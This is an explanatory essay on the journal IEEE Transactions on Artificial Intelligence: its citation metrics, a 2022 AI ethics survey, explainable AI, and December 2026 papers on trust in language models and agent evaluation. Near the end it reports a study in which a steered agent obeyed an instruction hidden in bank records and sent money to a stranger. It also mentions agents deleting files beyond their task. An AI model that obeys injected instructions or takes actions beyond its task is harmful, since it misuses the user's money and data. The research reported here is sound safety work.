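| Citations per document, three years | 8.6 | Average citations in 2024 to documents from the previous three years |
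| Citations per document, four years | 9.3 | The same average over four years |

The three-year average was 4.5 in 2021, so TAI's papers were cited more on average even as their number multiplied. Clarivate's Journal Impact Factor, the best-known measure of this kind, uses a two-year window. IEEE (2026) named ten of its journals that received their first impact factor in June 2026. TAI was not among them, and it is unclear whether the journal already had one.

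SCImago also counts how many of a journal's documents are cited in public policy documents, and for TAI the count was zero in every year from 2020 to 2024. This is surprising because TAI published two reviews of AI and COVID-19 in its first volume, and it may reflect a gap in the data.

### How many papers concern trust

Titles give a rough idea of how much of this work is about trustworthy AI. The narrow count below includes titles that contain a word for trust, ethics, fairness, explanation, robustness or privacy, such as "robust" or "private". The broad count adds titles that describe one of those subjects in other words, such as a title about an attack on a neural network.

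| | 2020 volume | December 2026 issue |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 21 | 25 |
| Narrow count | 0 | 6 (24%) |
| Broad count | 2 (10%) | 8 (32%) |

One of the two papers from 2020 is about attacks that fool image-recognition networks by altering colours, and the other is about a classifier that tolerates errors. Of the six papers in the narrow count for December 2026, three are about privacy, two about robustness and one about trust. The broad count adds a paper on a framework for evaluating AI agents and one on a fault-tolerant controller for an underwater robot.

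None of the 25 titles from December 2026 mentions ethics, fairness or explanation. The increase is entirely in subjects that engineers can easily turn into technical requirements.

A single issue of the journal is a small sample, in which one paper changes the share by four percentage points. Counting by title also misses some relevant papers. One paper in the December issue prepares data for Tsetlin machines, which learn logical rules that people can read, but its title does not mention explanation. Including titles with the word "robust" can make the count too high. In a paper on predicting when industrial equipment will fail, the word may mean only that the predictions hold up when the data are noisy.

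Rankless (2026), a website that uses the open database OpenAlex, covers TAI's whole run and lists adversarial robustness as the journal's largest topic, with 70 of 989 papers. An adversarial attack looks for a small change *δ* to an input *x* that alters the output of a classifier *f*, so that *f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)*. For example, modifying a few pixels might make a classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. A classifier is robust at *x* if no change below a chosen size can alter its output. Adversarial robustness was also the largest topic in a 2025 Rankless snapshot, with 66 of 853 papers.

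### An overview of AI ethics

*An Overview of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, a survey by Huang, Zhang and colleagues, is the journal's main work on ethics. It went online in July 2022 and appeared in the August 2023 issue. Two of its four authors worked at Huawei, the Chinese technology company, which also helped to fund it. The survey has 310 citations in Scopus, while the journal's papers average about seven, according to Rankless.

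The survey sorts ethical issues by whether they harm individuals, society or the environment. The individual level covers safety, privacy, autonomy and dignity. The societal level covers fairness, accountability, transparency, surveillance, human control of AI, democracy, jobs and human relationships. The environmental level covers natural resources, pollution, energy and sustainability. Huang and colleagues compared four earlier schemes and found that each left something out, most often the environment.

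The survey's scheme is easy to remember and works well as a checklist, but it is less useful for deciding what to do, because its levels overlap and do not identify causes. When a hiring program rejects a woman because of her sex, she is harmed as an individual, though the scheme classes fairness as a "societal" issue. The cause may be biased data, a badly chosen goal or a manager who trusts the program too much, and each needs a different remedy. Another part of the survey helps with this by linking issues to five stages of a system's life, from analysing the business problem to monitoring the finished product.

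The survey says very little about human extinction, the danger that Yudkowsky and Soares put first. It mentions extinction once, while describing public fears of superintelligence in someone else's scheme. Its own scheme covers human control of AI in a single sentence on the need for safeguards. The survey doesn't mention that some researchers consider the risk of extinction the most important ethical issue in AI.

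#### What the guidelines agree on

Huang and colleagues collected 146 sets of ethical guidelines that governments, companies and other organisations had issued since 2015. They started from an earlier review of 84 and added newer ones. Of the 146, 53 were issued in 2018, more than in any other year. They included only documents available in English, so the collection probably under-represents countries that publish in other languages.

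They identified eleven principles. Five recur most often: transparency, fairness, responsibility, privacy and non-maleficence (not causing harm). The other six are beneficence, freedom and autonomy, solidarity, sustainability, trust, and dignity. The earlier review had found the same top five, so adding 62 documents barely changed the result.

Yet Huang and colleagues also conclude that there is no consensus on AI ethics. Both findings can be true because organisations can endorse the same principle but disagree about what it requires, and counting the principles in guidelines cannot settle that disagreement. For example, a bank and a civil rights group may both endorse fairness. The bank may mean applying the same credit threshold to everyone, while the group may want equally creditworthy people from every community to have the same chance of a loan. If the bank's data predict repayment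 less accurately for one community, a single threshold can deny its creditworthy members that equal chance.

#### Putting ethics into practice

The survey divides responses to these issues into ethical, technological and legal approaches. The ethical approaches try to build moral reasoning into the machine. A top-down system follows rules that its designers took from a moral theory, a bottom-up system learns from examples of how people behave, and a hybrid does both.

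Suppose a care robot reminds a patient to take a pill and the patient refuses. A top-down robot might have a rule to respect a refusal unless the patient faces serious harm. Its designers can predict and explain what it will do, but they have to define "serious" in advance. A bottom-up robot could learn from thousands of decisions by nurses and handle cases that no rule covered. But it would also learn the nurses' mistakes, and nobody could easily check what it had learned. A hybrid might learn from the nurses within fixed limits, although its designers would still have to decide what happens when what it has learned conflicts with those limits.

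Technological approaches change AI methods to remove a particular fault. Huang and colleagues found such approaches for the five leading principles but none for beneficence, autonomy or dignity. They suggest that these three principles may be difficult to address technically or unsuited to it.

Privacy shows what the other principles lack. One of the methods in the survey is differential privacy, which has an exact definition. Let *D* and *D′* be two sets of data that differ in one person's record, and let *M* be a randomised algorithm. *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible outputs,

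Pr[*M(D)* ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*M(D′)* ∈ *S*].

In differential privacy, when ε is small, an algorithm's output is almost equally likely with or without any one person's record, so it reveals little about that person. Engineers can prove that an algorithm meets this condition, but nobody has a comparable mathematical condition for dignity. This probably helps to explain why a journal of theories and methodologies has many papers on privacy and few on dignity.

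Huang and colleagues give only a short list of legal approaches, which includes the European Union's data protection regulation of 2016 and Brazil's of 2018. In it, they wrongly state that the United States passed a law on automated vehicles in 2017. Only the House of Representatives passed the bill.

#### Testing whether a machine is ethical

Huang and colleagues believed they were the first to survey how to evaluate ethical AI. They describe three methods: testing, verification and standards.

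The best-known test is the moral Turing test, in which a judge questions a person and a machine about morality. The machine passes if the judge cannot tell them apart. This avoids choosing a moral theory, but it rewards talking well about ethics rather than acting well. In a later version, the judge reads paired descriptions of a person's and a machine's actions and picks the less moral action in each pair. The machine passes if the judge does not pick its actions more often than the person's. That is still a low standard, since the machine could pass by matching a person who does not behave especially well.

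Engineers use formal verification to try to prove that a system behaves correctly. They write a model *S* of the system, a model *E* of its environment and a required property Φ. A program then checks whether *S* always satisfies Φ in *E*, and usually supplies a counterexample if it doesn't. For a delivery robot, Φ might be "never exceed walking speed when a person is within two metres". The proof is only as reliable as the models, and a property such as "treat people with respect" is very hard to write as Φ.

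A more practical weakness of standards is that they take resources to apply. Huang and colleagues observe that a few large companies, such as IBM and Microsoft, had put their own standards into practice, while smaller firms lacked the resources to do so.

The paper's impact statement says AI ethics is important to industry, government and society as well as to academia. But it names only researchers as people the paper will help, by giving them an overview of the field, and it mentions no harm the work could do.

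#### What has changed since

ChatGPT appeared four months after the survey went online, and parts of the survey quickly became outdated. A conversational moral test is now much less informative, because language models trained on human writing can discuss ethics fluently whatever they would do in practice. The hybrid approach, which combines top-down principles with bottom-up training, has become common. In Anthropic's "constitutional AI", introduced in December 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, and then learns from the results.

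The law has also changed since the survey, which lists the EU's AI Act as a 2021 proposal. The Act came into force in August 2024, and an amendment has since postponed its requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Most of the 146 guidelines in the survey were written when AI systems made predictions and people decided what to do with them. Newer guidelines also cover AI agents, which carry out tasks. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, advises organisations to decide which uses suit an agent and to limit its permissions before deploying it.

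### Explainable and interpretable AI

In April 2024 TAI published a special issue of seven articles, intended to cover different aspects of explainable AI. Subbalakshmi, Samek and Hu introduced it in a two-page *Guest Editorial* (2024). They wrote that the subject matters because people want to use AI in critical areas such as health and finance, where it has to be trustworthy, and explanation helps to make it so.

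The guest editors distinguish interpretable AI from explainable AI. An interpretable model is built under constraints from its field that make it easier for people to understand, so it is not a black box. Explainable AI usually means a method for explaining a separate black-box model.

A bank could build an interpretable model by adding up points for income, debts and missed payments, with a rule that another missed payment can never improve the score. A loan officer can check the whole calculation. The rule alone would not make a model interpretable, because a neural network with a million connections could obey it and still be unreadable.

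If the bank used such a network, it would need a separate method to explain each decision. Samek helped to develop one called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the network's output score and shares it out backwards, one layer at a time, until every input has a portion. In its basic form, unit *i* receives

*Rᵢ* = Σⱼ (*aᵢwᵢⱼ* / Σₖ *aₖwₖⱼ*) *Rⱼ*,

where *aᵢ* is the unit's activation, *wᵢⱼ* is the strength of its connection to unit *j* in the next layer, and *Rⱼ* is the relevance that *j* has already received. If *j* has a relevance of 8, and two units contributed 3 and 1 to it, they receive 6 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the portions at the end add up to the original score. The loan officer might learn that missed payments account for most of a refusal.

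Researchers disagree about whether such explanations are good enough for important decisions. Cynthia Rudin of Duke University argued in 2019 that they are not, because an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong in some cases, or it could replace the model. She also argued that interpretable models are often just as accurate for data with meaningful categories such as income or age. A 2018 experiment gave further reason to be wary. Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned weights of image-recognition networks with random ones and found that some popular methods still produced much the same explanations, so those methods could hardly have been describing what the networks had learned.

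The main reply is that no interpretable model matches large neural networks at understanding images or language, so for those tasks the choice is between an imperfect explanation and none. This seems right, but it does not apply to a bank with a few dozen columns of data, which should probably try an interpretable model first.

Explanation is not always necessary for trust. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see that it worked. Careful testing could justify using an unexplained AI system in the same way, as long as the cases it is used on resemble the test cases. Explanation is most valuable when those cases might differ, since it can reveal that a system has been right for a bad reason.

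### Trust, agents and privacy in December 2026

Large language models, a newer kind of black box, appear in the titles of five of the 25 papers in the December 2026 issue. Alessio Plebe's twelve-page "Mechanistic Evidence for Trust-Related Representations in Large Language Models" belongs to a field that studies what happens inside a model as well as what it writes. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, which researchers treat as a vector. A representation of trust would be a pattern in those vectors that correlates with trust.

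"Trust-related" could refer to how trustworthy a piece of text seems or to how far a model relies on what its user says. Two studies published elsewhere in 2026 illustrate the difference, though neither is evidence for Plebe's findings. *Do You Trust Me?* (2026) addresses the first meaning, investigating where signs of trustworthiness arise in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models and how well researchers can read them from the models' vectors. If researchers can read them, the models contain the information, but they might never use it.

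Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) took up the second question in *TrustMI* and tested for a causal effect. They built 2,000 conversations, each with two helpful replies, one that relied on a claim the user had made and one that did not. From these they learned a vector *v* for each layer, then added it to the layer's activation *h* while the model was running, giving *h + αv*. A positive *α* made the model more trusting and a negative *α* made it less trusting in all six models they tried, which came from the Qwen, Olmo and Llama families.

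In one example, an agent was adding up a user's spending when it found a message in the bank records telling it to send money to a stranger. With *α* = −2, it ignored the message and answered the user's question, but with *α* = +2 it made the payment. This matters for safety because attackers hide instructions in material that agents read. Lasnier and colleagues caution that changing behaviour in this way does not prove that a model has a unique "trust" direction. "Mechanistic evidence" can therefore mean anything from a readable pattern to a tested cause, which is much stronger evidence.

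The same issue includes SAGE, a framework by Hamdan, Dentamaro, Pirlo and Cheriet for evaluating language-model agents before deployment. Its four parts are stabilise, assess, govern and enforce. The last two go beyond the testing, verification and standards in the 2022 survey because they are ways of controlling an agent as well as measuring it.

Agents need their own kind of evaluation because small errors add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and errors are independent and never corrected, it completes *n* steps without a mistake with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, the probability is about 37% for a hundred steps. An agent can also do damage while reaching a correct result, for example by deleting files it did not need to touch, and a test that checks only the final answer would miss it.

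Huang and colleagues had complained that most research improves one ethical property at a time, although a real system needs several, which can conflict. Another December paper, by Rahulamathavan and colleagues, addresses this gap in federated learning, in which many users train a shared model without handing over their data. Each user sends only an update to the model, and a central server combines the updates. But an update can reveal private information, so users may want to encrypt it. Homomorphic encryption lets the server combine updates without decrypting them.

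Encryption makes it harder to protect the model from dishonest users who send updates designed to spoil it. The server would normally look for suspicious updates and discard them, but it cannot inspect encrypted ones. Protecting privacy therefore makes robustness harder to achieve, and Rahulamathavan and colleagues set out to provide both. Their paper is technical and its title does not mention ethics, but it addresses a conflict between two of the five principles that the guidelines most often endorse.
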